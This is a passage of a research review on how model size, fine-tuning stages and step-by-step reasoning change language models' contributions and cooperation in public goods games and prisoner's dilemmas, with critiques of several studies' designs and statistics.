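| 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 32B | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In one game, the 4B model gave everything, while the 32B model was giving nothing by the end. In the other, the 4B model never cooperated, while the 32B model cooperated in 95% of rounds. Neither model can be described as generous or selfish in general, and taken separately, the two games would support opposite conclusions about size.

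A larger model might be responding to differences between the two games. Mutual cooperation triples a player's earnings in this prisoner's dilemma, from 1 to 3, whereas full contribution in the public goods game raises them by 60%, from 20 to 32. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can also punish its partner by defecting in the next round, but withholding a contribution in the public goods game hurts all three partners, whether or not they cooperated. This explanation fits the 32B model but not the 4B model, which behaved roughly as one would expect if the payoffs were reversed.

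The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports a trend in the same direction for the prisoner's dilemma, across a much larger set of models. More than 100 models played each other repeatedly, for about 10,000 games in all. Within a series, smaller models defected more than larger ones. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice, though each model played some 200 games. The post gives no cooperation rates by size, so readers cannot judge how large or regular the trend is. It also ranks the models by their results against one another, and defecting more often was only moderately correlated with winning (below 0.5).

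The results of the tournament and Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma therefore agree in direction, but neither supports a prediction about public goods games. Struwe and colleagues warned against such predictions for people, and the Qwen3 results show that the warning applies at least as strongly to language models.

### Small and large commercial models

Bin Tareaf ran his experiments on a single consumer graphics card, which could not hold models larger than the ones he tested. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers through their commercial interfaces. The models played 38 games, most for ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and each model's cooperation rate is its average over those ten.

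OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for the models in this set, so size here means the developer's product tier. This assumes that a model sold as "Nano" or "Haiku" is smaller than one sold as "Opus" from the same period.

| Developer and generation | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 and 4.6 | Haiku 4.5: 39.8%, or 39.3% with extended thinking | Four Sonnet and Opus models: 69.0% to 71.5% |
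| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Nano: 15.1%; Mini: 38.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 series | Nano: 1.5%; Mini: 6.3% | GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | Flash: 56.8% | 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

In the Anthropic and OpenAI rows, larger models cooperate more. Affonso suggests that they have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text. The Google row does not fit this pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash cooperated as often as Gemini 3 Pro and considerably more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

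### What the cooperation rates include

Three of Affonso's ten cooperation games are public goods games, in which four players each contribute 0 to 10 tokens. Their MPCRs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The raw data are public, but the paper gives no separate results for these three games. The ten-game average also contains four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill split equally, and a game about whether to go to a crowded bar.

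Most of the trials in the average are probably prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso lists 13 scripted opponents for the prisoner's dilemma and three general-purpose ones for every game. If each of the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma was played against all 13, about 52 of each large Claude model's 71 to 90 cooperation trials were prisoner's dilemmas and about nine were public goods games. The trend by tier is therefore mostly further evidence on the prisoner's dilemma, and it agrees with the forum tournament.

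Separate figures for the three public goods games would also need to be interpreted carefully. Affonso pairs a model with one opponent at a time and doesn't explain who the other two players are. The cooperation rate is the fraction of rounds in which a model chose the cooperative action. That definition is clear when there are two actions, but not when there are eleven possible contributions.

The payoff rule is also odd as written, since it multiplies the pool by the MPCR and then shares it equally, when the multiplier should be the MPCR times the number of players. Under the stated rule, a token contributed at the highest setting would pay 0.2 to each of the four players, or 0.8 in total, so the group would do best if nobody contributed. The mistake may be in the description and not in the program, but it would matter a great deal to anyone reusing the data.

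### Different opponents for small and large models

The small and large models faced different sets of opponents. Sixteen models, mostly from the cheaper tiers, played each other, copies of themselves, and scripted strategies such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, with five trials per combination. Nine larger models played only the scripted strategies, once per combination, because they cost 10 to 30 times more per trial.

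A cooperation rate depends on whom a model meets. Claude Haiku 4.5 spent many of its games with partners like GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates, while Claude Opus 4.6 never met such a model. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected, along with the number of rounds of each kind. Those figures allow a rough correction:

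| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Share of rounds that followed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |

Weighting the first two columns by the third gives about 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku, a gap of 31 points, close to the published one. If opponents had cooperated with Haiku as often as they did with Opus, Haiku's rate would rise to about 51%. If opponents had cooperated with Opus only as often as they did with Haiku, Opus's rate would fall to about 49%. Either change would shrink the gap to roughly half or less, to 17 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

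This correction is somewhat too large, because an opponent that copies the last move cooperates more with a model that cooperates more, so Opus itself causes that part of the difference. Even so, much of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's tiers may come from the opponents. But no mixture of opponents would bring GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 close together, because Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5.4.

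The fairest comparisons by size are between the small models, which all faced the same kinds of opponents. GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated in 15.1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 Mini, which is from the same generation and played the same number of trials per combination, in 38.5%. GPT-5 Mini also cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano, but both rates were so close to zero that the difference is small. These two pairs, both from OpenAI, are probably the paper's best evidence that larger models cooperate more.

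### Developers and generations

Affonso concludes that developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation, but the 25 published rates support this only weakly. Grouping the models by their seven developers accounts for about 40% of the variance. Splitting them by tier, into the sixteen models of the first design (average 30%) and the nine of the second (average 55%), accounts for about 36%. By chance alone, assigning the models at random to seven groups would account for 25% of the variance on average, compared with about 4% for two groups. Tier is therefore at least as good a predictor as developer, although the two designs used different opponents, which inflates the apparent effect of tier.

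Differences between model generations also complicate comparisons by size. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell 33-fold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Part of that drop comes from the change from Mini to Nano. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell eightfold over three generations, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. All six Mini and Flash models were tested in the same design, so the opponents cannot explain why cooperation fell in one line and rose in the other.

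Among the larger models, cooperation does not consistently rise or fall from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, with 95% confidence intervals of 40 to 57% and 17 to 29%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro, and the intervals do not overlap for either pair. Cooperation can apparently differ as much between minor versions as between a small model and a large one.

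Other comparisons between model generations are just as mixed. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. In the public goods game, the older model's contributions ended at 0.89 of the endowment and the newer one's at 0.48. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to write strategies as programs, then let populations of hundreds of these programs interact. When the agents put individual gain ahead of collective benefit, more recent models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. That condition tests how well a model writes a selfish strategy, so the older models' groups may have done better partly because their selfish strategies were less effective.

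Affonso's newest models date from the first months of 2026, and none of Bin Tareaf's is newer than Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, so the two studies offer little evidence about models released since the middle of 2026. *CoopEval* reports that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. If that holds across sizes, every model would contribute nothing or close to nothing in a one-shot game, and the game would no longer show any effect of size.

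### Size and fine-tuning together

Size might also have different effects before and after fine-tuning. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested this early on in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, with models from the GPT-3 and UnifiedQA families, using short stories instead of games with stated payoffs. In one story, a wealthy man decides how much to share with a friend in financial trouble, and the model chooses among a generous, an equal and a stingy split. Other stories involved a prisoner's dilemma, a reaction to an unfair offer, or a punishment for breaking an agreement.

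Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones tended to choose options that a reader could see as cooperative. The other models' choices varied little with size, which suggests that scale mattered mainly when combined with instruction training. This may be because larger models learn more thoroughly what their trainers reward, or because they understand the stories more accurately and the friendly answer is fairly easy to spot.

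The stories were a weakness. Chan and colleagues kept 786, but the prisoner's dilemmas were hard to write correctly. They accepted only 34% of the prisoner's dilemmas that a language model wrote, and when people or models judged whether a story had the right structure, the rate of wrongly accepted stories reached 0.85 for that game. All the stories involve two parties, so none tests whether a model free-rides on a group.

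Later public goods studies have tended to vary either size or fine-tuning while holding the other roughly fixed. Liu and colleagues' *Coopshift* follows seven model families through the stages of training, but includes only one size of each. Four are 7B, two are 8B, and the smallest, SmolLM2, is 1.7B. Bin Tareaf and Affonso vary size but include no base models. Testing Chan and colleagues' result in a public goods game would require varying both size and fine-tuning, for example by comparing the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 at each of its four sizes.

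Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite another finding that favours larger models. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which models share a resource that overuse destroys, smaller models often failed to sustain the resource. Sustaining it requires planning ahead as well as restraint, so a small model could fail without any selfish intention.

### Why size is hard to isolate

A larger model nearly always differs from a smaller one in other ways too, most visibly in generation, because developers release new sizes at different times. Affonso's comparison of GPT-5 Nano with GPT-5.4 spans several version numbers as well as two tiers. Cooperation changed so much between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 that nobody can tell how much of the 47-point gap between GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 is due to size.

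Models of the same generation also differ in their training data and methods. A developer may give a large model more text, more rounds of preference training, or a different mixture of tasks. A model rewarded for being helpful may contribute more than one rewarded for correct mathematics, regardless of size. Outsiders rarely know enough about these choices to correct for them.

Distillation also links models of different sizes, because a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. The small model may then copy the larger model's contributions without being able to work out the payoffs that led to them, which would hide a real effect of size. It may also copy imperfectly and end up with a habit that neither model would have acquired alone. The 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 in Bin Tareaf's set was distilled this way, so its results don't show what a 7B model learns by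 itself.

Numerical compression affects the open models in particular. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, so a 32B model needs about 64 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, more than a consumer graphics card holds. Researchers fit larger models by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which slightly changes the probabilities of the model's answers. Bin Tareaf ran three models in a compressed format called AWQ, one in an 8-bit format, and the other eight at their original precision. Qwen3-32B was almost certainly compressed, and the 14B models, at about 28 gigabytes, may have been too.

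The smallest and largest Qwen3 models thus differ in precision as well as size. Rounding seems unlikely to turn a model that gives everything into one that gives nothing, but it could shift a model that is almost equally likely to give 0 or 10 points. The 32B model's varied first-round contributions suggest that its choice was less fixed than those of the smaller models.

Model size is also distinct from capability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* compares eight widely used models in a setting where they give up almost nothing by helping and are instructed to help. Capability did not predict how much they cooperated. Because the models had nothing to gain by withholding help, this was not a public goods game, but the result is evidence against assuming that more capable models will cooperate more.

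Researchers can remove some of these confounds easily. Running Qwen3-8B at both its original and compressed precision would show how much rounding changes contributions, and giving all four sizes the same scripted partners would stop each model from influencing how its group plays. Separating the effect of size from the effects of data, fine-tuning and distillation is harder, because it means training several models from scratch on the same text by the same method, which few people outside the large developers can afford at 32B.

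## Base models compared with their fine-tuned versions

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of parameters and pretraining text, so comparing them avoids most of the confounds that make the effect of model size hard to isolate. Many researchers expect the comparison to show that training a model to be helpful makes it more generous.

### Why fine-tuning might raise contributions

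Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, make the usual argument that fine-tuned models should favour cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers because developers train them on the judgements of human raters, who approve of such answers. The models should favour these answers even in games where real people bluff and retaliate.

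Early tests of chatbots fitted this account. Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly in the dictator game than human participants did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma. But it describes Llama 3, also a fine-tuned model, as uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. Testing a fine-tuned model alone cannot show whether its generosity, or lack of it, came from fine-tuning or from the pretraining text.

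The mathematics of reward training does not settle the direction either. Shapira and colleagues give the result that training ideally reaches when it rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point:

new probability of answer *x* ∝ old probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

*r*(*x*) is the reward for the answer, and *β* sets how strongly the penalty limits changes from the base model. Suppose a base model is equally likely to contribute or keep its money, and the reward for contributing is higher by 2*β*. Training multiplies the odds of contributing by e², about 7.4, so the model contributes 88% of the time. If the reward for keeping is higher by the same amount, it contributes 12% of the time. A rater might reward contributing because it is kind, or keeping the money because it is the textbook answer to a game theory question.

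Supervised fine-tuning can also increase or decrease cooperation, depending on the examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives, and proposed fine-tuning models on examples that express either rational or moral preferences.

### Seven families at three stages

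In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues test the expectation directly by comparing the base model in each of seven families with a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a version after further training on preferences or rewards, which they call "aligned". In four families the last step is direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the answer raters preferred in each pair. The other three use reinforcement learning, in one case on mathematics.

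In their binary public goods game, each player has one unit to contribute or keep. Groups of three or five copies play 200 rounds at an MPCR of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 or 0.4, and see at most the last two rounds in some games and the last 40 in others. The researchers ran five games for each combination of settings. With 40 rounds visible, the average contribution rates across the seven families were:

| Version | MPCR 0.8 | MPCR 0.6 | MPCR 0.5 | MPCR 0.4 | Fitted fall, in points |
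|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 2.9 |
| SFT | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% | 9.8 |
| Aligned | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% | 10.5 |

The last column comes from a straight line fitted to all four points. On average, fine-tuned models contributed less than base models at every MPCR, and their contributions fell more as contributing became more expensive. Nearly all of the drop in average contributions appeared at the SFT stage.

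Lower contributions make the whole group poorer. With five players and an MPCR of 0.8, each contributed unit returns four units to the group, so the average payoff per round is 1 + 3*p*, where *p* is the contribution rate. At the average rates in the table, base models in such groups would earn about 2.8 units per round and aligned models about 2.3.

A flat response to the MPCR is not necessarily a mistake in this game. In the least rewarding setting, with three players and an MPCR of 0.4, each player earns 1.2 units per round if everyone contributes fully. A player who defects earns 1.8 once, but then earns 0.2 less than before in every later round if the others stop contributing, and the stated 99% chance of another round implies 99 more rounds on average. Contributing can therefore be more profitable than defecting at every MPCR in the experiment, provided the others retaliate. The interpretation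 of the base models' flat line depends on whether anything else changes their choices.

### The average hides opposite results

No base model contributed at a rate near 57%. The table below gives each family's contribution rate with 40 rounds visible, averaged over the four MPCRs.

| Family (base model, then fine-tuned line where the name differs) | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 99.9% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
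| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 98.8% | 35.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1, then Tülu 3, 8B | 98.5% | 37.7% | 30.0% |
| Mistral, then Zephyr, 7B | 48.1% | 54.0% | 88.9% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 36.8% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3, then Nemotron-Cascade, 8B | 15.5% | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3, 7B | 9.6% | 6.8% | 12.6% |

Three base models contributed almost every time, and fine-tuning cut their rates by more than 60 percentage points. In the other four families, the average rose at each stage, from 27.5% to 38.3% to 47.2%. Grouping the families by their base rates exaggerates this contrast, because a model that contributes 99% of the time has almost no room to increase. Still, the aligned version contributed more than the base in four of the seven families, so the drop in the overall average depends on the other three.

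The final stage of training also had opposite effects in the two model lines. Preference training raised the Mistral line from 54% to 89%, while reinforcement learning lowered DeepSeekMath from 36% to 4%. "Aligned" is a poor label for both, since the DeepSeekMath version was trained in mathematics, which has little to do with helping others.

Liu and colleagues calculate that differences between families account for 90.8% of the variation in the gap between the SFT and base versions, and differences between payoff settings account for the rest. Averaged over the payoff settings, the gap is about −20 points, but with seven families a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −58 to +17. The data are therefore compatible with fine-tuning having no overall effect on contributions, or even a positive one, but they rule out that it reliably raises contributions in repeated play.

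The response to payoffs also varies between models. OLMo-3 accounts for most of the base models' fitted fall of 2.9 points, and its own fall of 17 points had a standard deviation of 25 across runs. After fine-tuning, InternLM2, Nemotron-Cascade and Tülu 3 show clear falls of 14 to 25 points. SmolLM2 and DeepSeekMath show almost none, even though their contribution levels changed a lot.

### One decision

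When models make a single decision, the public goods game offers some support for the common expectation that aligned models contribute more. In one-shot play, aligned versions contributed an average of 8.6 points more than SFT versions. The difference was fairly consistent across the seven families (standard deviation 6.8 points), and a rough 95% interval for the average runs from 2 to 15 points. In repeated play with 40 visible rounds, the average difference was close to zero (−0.8 points) and the standard deviation rose to 20 points.

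For the one-shot public goods game, Liu and colleagues report only the difference in contribution rates between the supervised fine-tuned and preference-trained versions, not the rates themselves. Preference training seems to increase contributions somewhat after supervised fine-tuning, but the result does not show whether either version contributes more than the base model.

NVIDIA published intermediate versions of Nemotron-Cascade, which it trained from Qwen3-8B, and Liu and colleagues tested seven of them in order. Their results give a fuller picture of this one family, but only as an average over five games: the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, a shared resource game, a volunteer's dilemma and a joint project.

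| Training completed | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 55.4% | 53.8% | 46.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| Human preferences | 55.9% | 58.3% | 38.6% |
| Following instructions | 67.1% | 64.5% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 65.3% | 54.2% |
| Programming | 61.4% | 60.6% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | 62.4% | 62.1% | 52.0% |

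Supervised fine-tuning lowered one-shot cooperation by about 15 points, and preference training restored it. Training the model to obey explicit instructions then raised cooperation by 6 to 15 points across all three settings, but also made the model less responsive to payoffs. With 40 rounds visible, cooperation fell by an average of 0.8 points as the payoffs worsened, compared with 12.6 points before this stage. Later training in mathematics changed little, which suggests that mathematical training in general did not cause the collapse in DeepSeekMath.

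The main comparison also depends on which version is used. For this family, the "aligned" model is the one trained on human preferences, which cooperated least of all seven with 40 rounds visible. The final model, after the software repair stage, cooperated more than the base model in every column. With a trust game included in the average, both the final and base models averaged 54% with 40 rounds visible.

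### Why longer records lower contributions

Fine-tuning changes how models respond to visible history more consistently across families than it changes contribution levels. Liu and colleagues averaged results over six two-action games, including the public goods game. When models saw 40 rounds of history instead of two, cooperation fell by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 for SFT models and 10.9 for aligned models. It fell in all seven families at both fine-tuned stages, and in six of them it fell more than in the base model. The exception was InternLM2, where cooperation fell by 7.6 points in the base model and 2.8 in the aligned version.

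The researchers suggest a feedback loop. If a model contributes less after a partner fails to contribute, the partner sees this and may cut back too, and neither readily starts again. When the prompt shows only the last two rounds, a lapse soon drops out of it, but when it shows the last 40, the lapse stays for 40 rounds. People may show a similar effect. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, anonymous groups of eight cooperated most when members could see an intermediate number of past encounters, out of a maximum of four.

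To test the effect of seeing past play, the researchers asked the fine-tuned models to make the same decision with and without saved records from earlier public goods games. Under the usual instructions about a likely next round, SFT models contributed about 42% of the time with the record and 58% without it, while aligned models contributed 41% and 63% of the time. The aligned models were thus slightly more generous than the SFT models only when the record was hidden. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, so the two conditions differ in more than the information about past play.

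Not all fine-tuned models show this decline. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had larger fine-tuned models play the public goods game without reasoning first. Llama-3.3-70B contributed in 99.5 to 100% of decisions across the whole range of 0 to 80 visible rounds. Llama-4-Scout fell from 100% with no visible rounds to about 70% with 80.

Part of the contrast with base models in *Coopshift* may be an artefact. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1 cooperated almost constantly before fine-tuning, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer cannot react much to a longer history. But the contrast also appears in the OLMo-3 and Qwen3 families, whose base models did vary their behaviour. With more history, cooperation rose by 1.7 points in the OLMo-3 base model but fell by 13.5 points in the version with supervised fine-tuning. It fell by 6 points in the Qwen3 base model and by nearly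 20 in the preference-trained version.

### What a base model's contribution means

The other games in *Coopshift* help show whether a base model is weighing the payoffs or merely picking a label, because the sensible choice differs between them. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses the player points and benefits only the other two. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough for everybody to get the reward, so volunteering makes sense if nobody else will. In the joint project, joining earns more than staying out if enough others join. A player who understands these rules would probably cooperate much more in the joint project than in the prisoner's dilemma.

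These are the ranges of the base models' cooperation rates across four payoff settings, with 40 rounds visible:

| Base model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 96% | 96–97% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 | 98–99% | 81–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| Mistral | 48–49% | 47–50% | 50–51% | 72–75% |
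| InternLM2 | 35–38% | 41–43% | 36% | 40–42% |
| Qwen3 | 13–18% | 0–1% | 82–98% | 100% |
| OLMo-3 | 3–20% | 1–2% | 30–83% | 90–98% |

SmolLM2 chose the cooperative action nearly every time in five games, but not in a sixth, the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus. High claims are the cooperative choice in that game, and SmolLM2's claims averaged about 4% of the way up the permitted range. Its cooperation in the other five games is hard to read as generosity. A habit of picking the first option would produce both results if the prompts list the cooperative action first and the claims from lowest to highest.

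InternLM2's cooperation rate stayed between 35 and 46% in every game where all players choose between the same two actions, including the shared resource game. Mistral's was close to 50% in three of these games, but higher in the joint project and shared resource games. Neither model responded much to the payoffs within a game. The simplest explanation for InternLM2's results, and for most of Mistral's, is that the models were nearly indifferent between the actions and slightly preferred one label.

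Unlike the other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo-3, the most recent of the seven, made choices that seem to reflect the games' rules. Both nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and nearly always joined the joint project, and OLMo-3's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as the cost of volunteering rose. They also contributed the least of the base models in the public goods game. Fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen3's contributions but barely changed OLMo-3's.

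The average fall from 58% to 37% is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning makes generous models selfish. Cooperation fell in the families whose base models gave nearly the same answer to everything, but not in the two whose base models clearly distinguished between games. Fine-tuning seems to have made the first group more sensitive to the game being played. For example, SmolLM2's base model cooperated almost 100% of the time in all three games. After both stages of fine-tuning, it cooperated in about 5% of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, 36% in the public goods game and 97% in the joint project.

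Responses to instructions about the future show a similar pattern in one game. Liu and colleagues gave each model the same invented record and told it either that this was the last round or that another round was 99% likely. In the shared-resource game, the second instruction raised restraint by 6 points for base models, 14 for SFT models and 25 for aligned models. But in the public goods game, no group's average changed by more than 4 points, so a group that is more sensitive to the instruction in one game may not be in another.

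### Reading the answer layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model for the source of its choice. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Bin Tareaf's.

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, and after the last layer the program converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can apply this conversion early, after any layer, to read a provisional answer, a technique called the logit lens. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos keep only the scores of the two action words, *s_C* for "Cooperate" and *s_D* for "Defect", and turn them into a probability:

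P(Cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s_D* − *s_C*))

This equals the model's actual preference between the two words at the last layer but approximates it at earlier layers, because training fitted the conversion only to the last layer's output.

In the instruction-tuned model, the provisional answer favoured "Defect" through layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 0.952 at layer 30 but dropped to 0.393 at the last layer, so the final answer favoured "Defect". In play, the model defected in almost every round. In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 0.60 by layer 13, reached about 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and never dropped back.

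Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that pretraining produced the cooperative leaning and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest that the leaning comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not measure this. In *Coopshift*, Llama-3.1-8B also became less cooperative, cooperating in 81 to 93% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions before fine-tuning and in 5 to 7% after the Tülu 3 training. The pattern in Llama is probably real, because it appeared again with a slightly different base model, fine-tuning by a different organisation and different prompts.

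It is less certain that this is a leaning towards cooperation. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the instruction-tuned model no longer showed the late rise. They did not report the same test on the base model. In other games with these neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first, and the prisoner's dilemma prompt lists "Cooperate" first. A base model's 0.99 could therefore reflect a preference for a word or for the first option, regardless of what the action does to the other player.

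The measurement has other weaknesses. The base model's curve comes from an older set of randomly generated prompts. The researchers did not retest the base model with the newer procedure, which put the instruction-tuned model's peak at 0.952 instead of near 0.80. They also gave both models plain text without the markers that separate turns in a chat. This is normal for a base model but not for an instruction-tuned one, so the instruction-tuned model's restraint in this test may differ from its restraint as a chatbot.

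A provisional answer may not predict behaviour, either. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of the drop at the last layer tracks behaviour across three instruction-tuned models when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Their own results contradict this for Llama-3-70B, which assigned a final probability of 0.821 to "Cooperate", the highest of the three, yet its copies almost always defected under such prompts. The readings match behaviour better when the models answer directly. The two models that end above 0.5 always cooperate, and the 8B model, which ends below 0.5, defects.

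### What fine-tuning adds or removes

These findings could be reconciled if fine-tuning moves a model towards an approved answer that depends on what the question looks like. For a prompt about sharing with a friend, the approved answer is the kind one, while a standard game with a payoff table looks like an exercise with a correct solution. Shapira and colleagues found evidence for the second case. They compared how well 120 base models and their fine-tuned versions predicted people's choices in games. In one-shot games with two players and two actions, the fine-tuned models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs. They also predicted people's choices better in 57 of 71 pairs, including in prisoner's dilemmas.

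The result reversed in repeated games, with base models winning 213 of 235 comparisons across bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Fine-tuned models still won the first round of bargaining, by 61 pairs to 32, but base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. The prompt format does not explain the base models' advantage, since they won about five times as often as fine-tuned models whether both received plain text or both received the chat format.

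This result seems to conflict with *Coopshift*, because fine-tuned models react more strongly to past rounds when they play but predict people's reactions to past rounds less well. Both findings could hold if fine-tuned models respond to past rounds differently from people, for example by withdrawing cooperation and not resuming it. Predicting a person's choice is also a different task from choosing, as Shapira and colleagues stress. A base model that plays strangely, by always contributing, might still complete a transcript of human play quite accurately.

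Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect beyond games. They measured how much probability models gave to 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Across three model families, fine-tuned models predicted these responses less well than their base models, whether developers had trained them to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The effects were small, with an average standardised difference of 0.11 for instruction tuning. A loss of randomness does not fully explain them. The fine-tuned models also matched people's choices less often than the base models did, which would not happen if they had only become more likely to give the most common answer.

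A base model's contributions are therefore a questionable measure of how generous the model is before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can remove a habitual answer, introduce an approved one, and make the model better at following the rules of the game, and all three change the contribution rate. Contributions might rise after fine-tuning because the model has become kinder, or because it now understands that the group could earn more.

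### What matched versions leave open

By comparing matched versions, Liu and colleagues could trace most of the change in how models respond to history to the SFT stage. Comparisons of finished products, such as Affonso's, can't do this. Liu and colleagues can't tell which part of the SFT examples caused the change, because each developer used its own mixture. In self-play, each version also met different partners, and the tests with identical records only partly solve this problem. The test that showed and hid saved records included no base models.

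The largest matched model in *Coopshift* has 8 billion parameters. The most widely used commercial models have no public base versions, and Binz and colleagues note that the largest models in the latest Qwen generations have none either. Results from small models may not carry over to larger or newer ones. Shapira and colleagues found that base models' advantage in predicting people grew with size. In bargaining, the correlation gap rose from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more. Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, so the effects of fine-tuning in 2023 or 2024 may be a poor guide to its effects in current models.

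In the layer-by-layer results, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B defected when answering directly, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated every time. Here too, either instruction tuning reduces cooperation less in large models, or their base versions behave differently to begin with. The developers have published base versions of all three larger models, so researchers could test this. A public goods game with neutral labels, listed in both orders, would show whether those base models respond to the payoffs or to the word "Cooperate".

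## Reasoning models and instructions to think step by step

Reasoning models receive further training after the stages of fine-tuning compared so far. Researchers can also prompt an ordinary fine-tuned model to reason step by step. Two studies from 2025 linked such reasoning to lower contributions. The usual explanation is that reasoning leads a model to the dominant strategy. Results from 2026 have complicated both the finding and the explanation.

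### Asking GPT-4o to think first

The cleanest test keeps the model the same and changes only what it has to write before answering. Li and Shirado did this with GPT-4o in their one-shot binary game. Contributing the 100 points lowers a player's own payoff by 50, whatever the others do, and raises the group's total by 100. The researchers gave the model no goal and told it that everything else, including any future interaction, was uncertain.

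GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado required it to list five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, to a little under 40%. With fifteen steps it was 33%, so adding steps beyond the first few made little difference.

In one of the five-step trials, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and finally allowed for uncertainty while maximising its own interest. Nobody had told it to maximise its own interest, so it introduced that goal itself while reasoning. A model that aimed to maximise the group's total would reach the opposite answer from the same comparison.

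The researchers also tested reflection, in which the model sees its first answer and may revise it before submitting. This lowered contributions by 57.7%, to roughly 40%. The result is weaker evidence than the step-by-step one, because asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong. Since the first answer is nearly always to contribute, almost any revision lowers the rate. Repeating the procedure on a game in which GPT-4o first keeps its points would show whether reflection makes the model more selfish or just more likely to change its answer.

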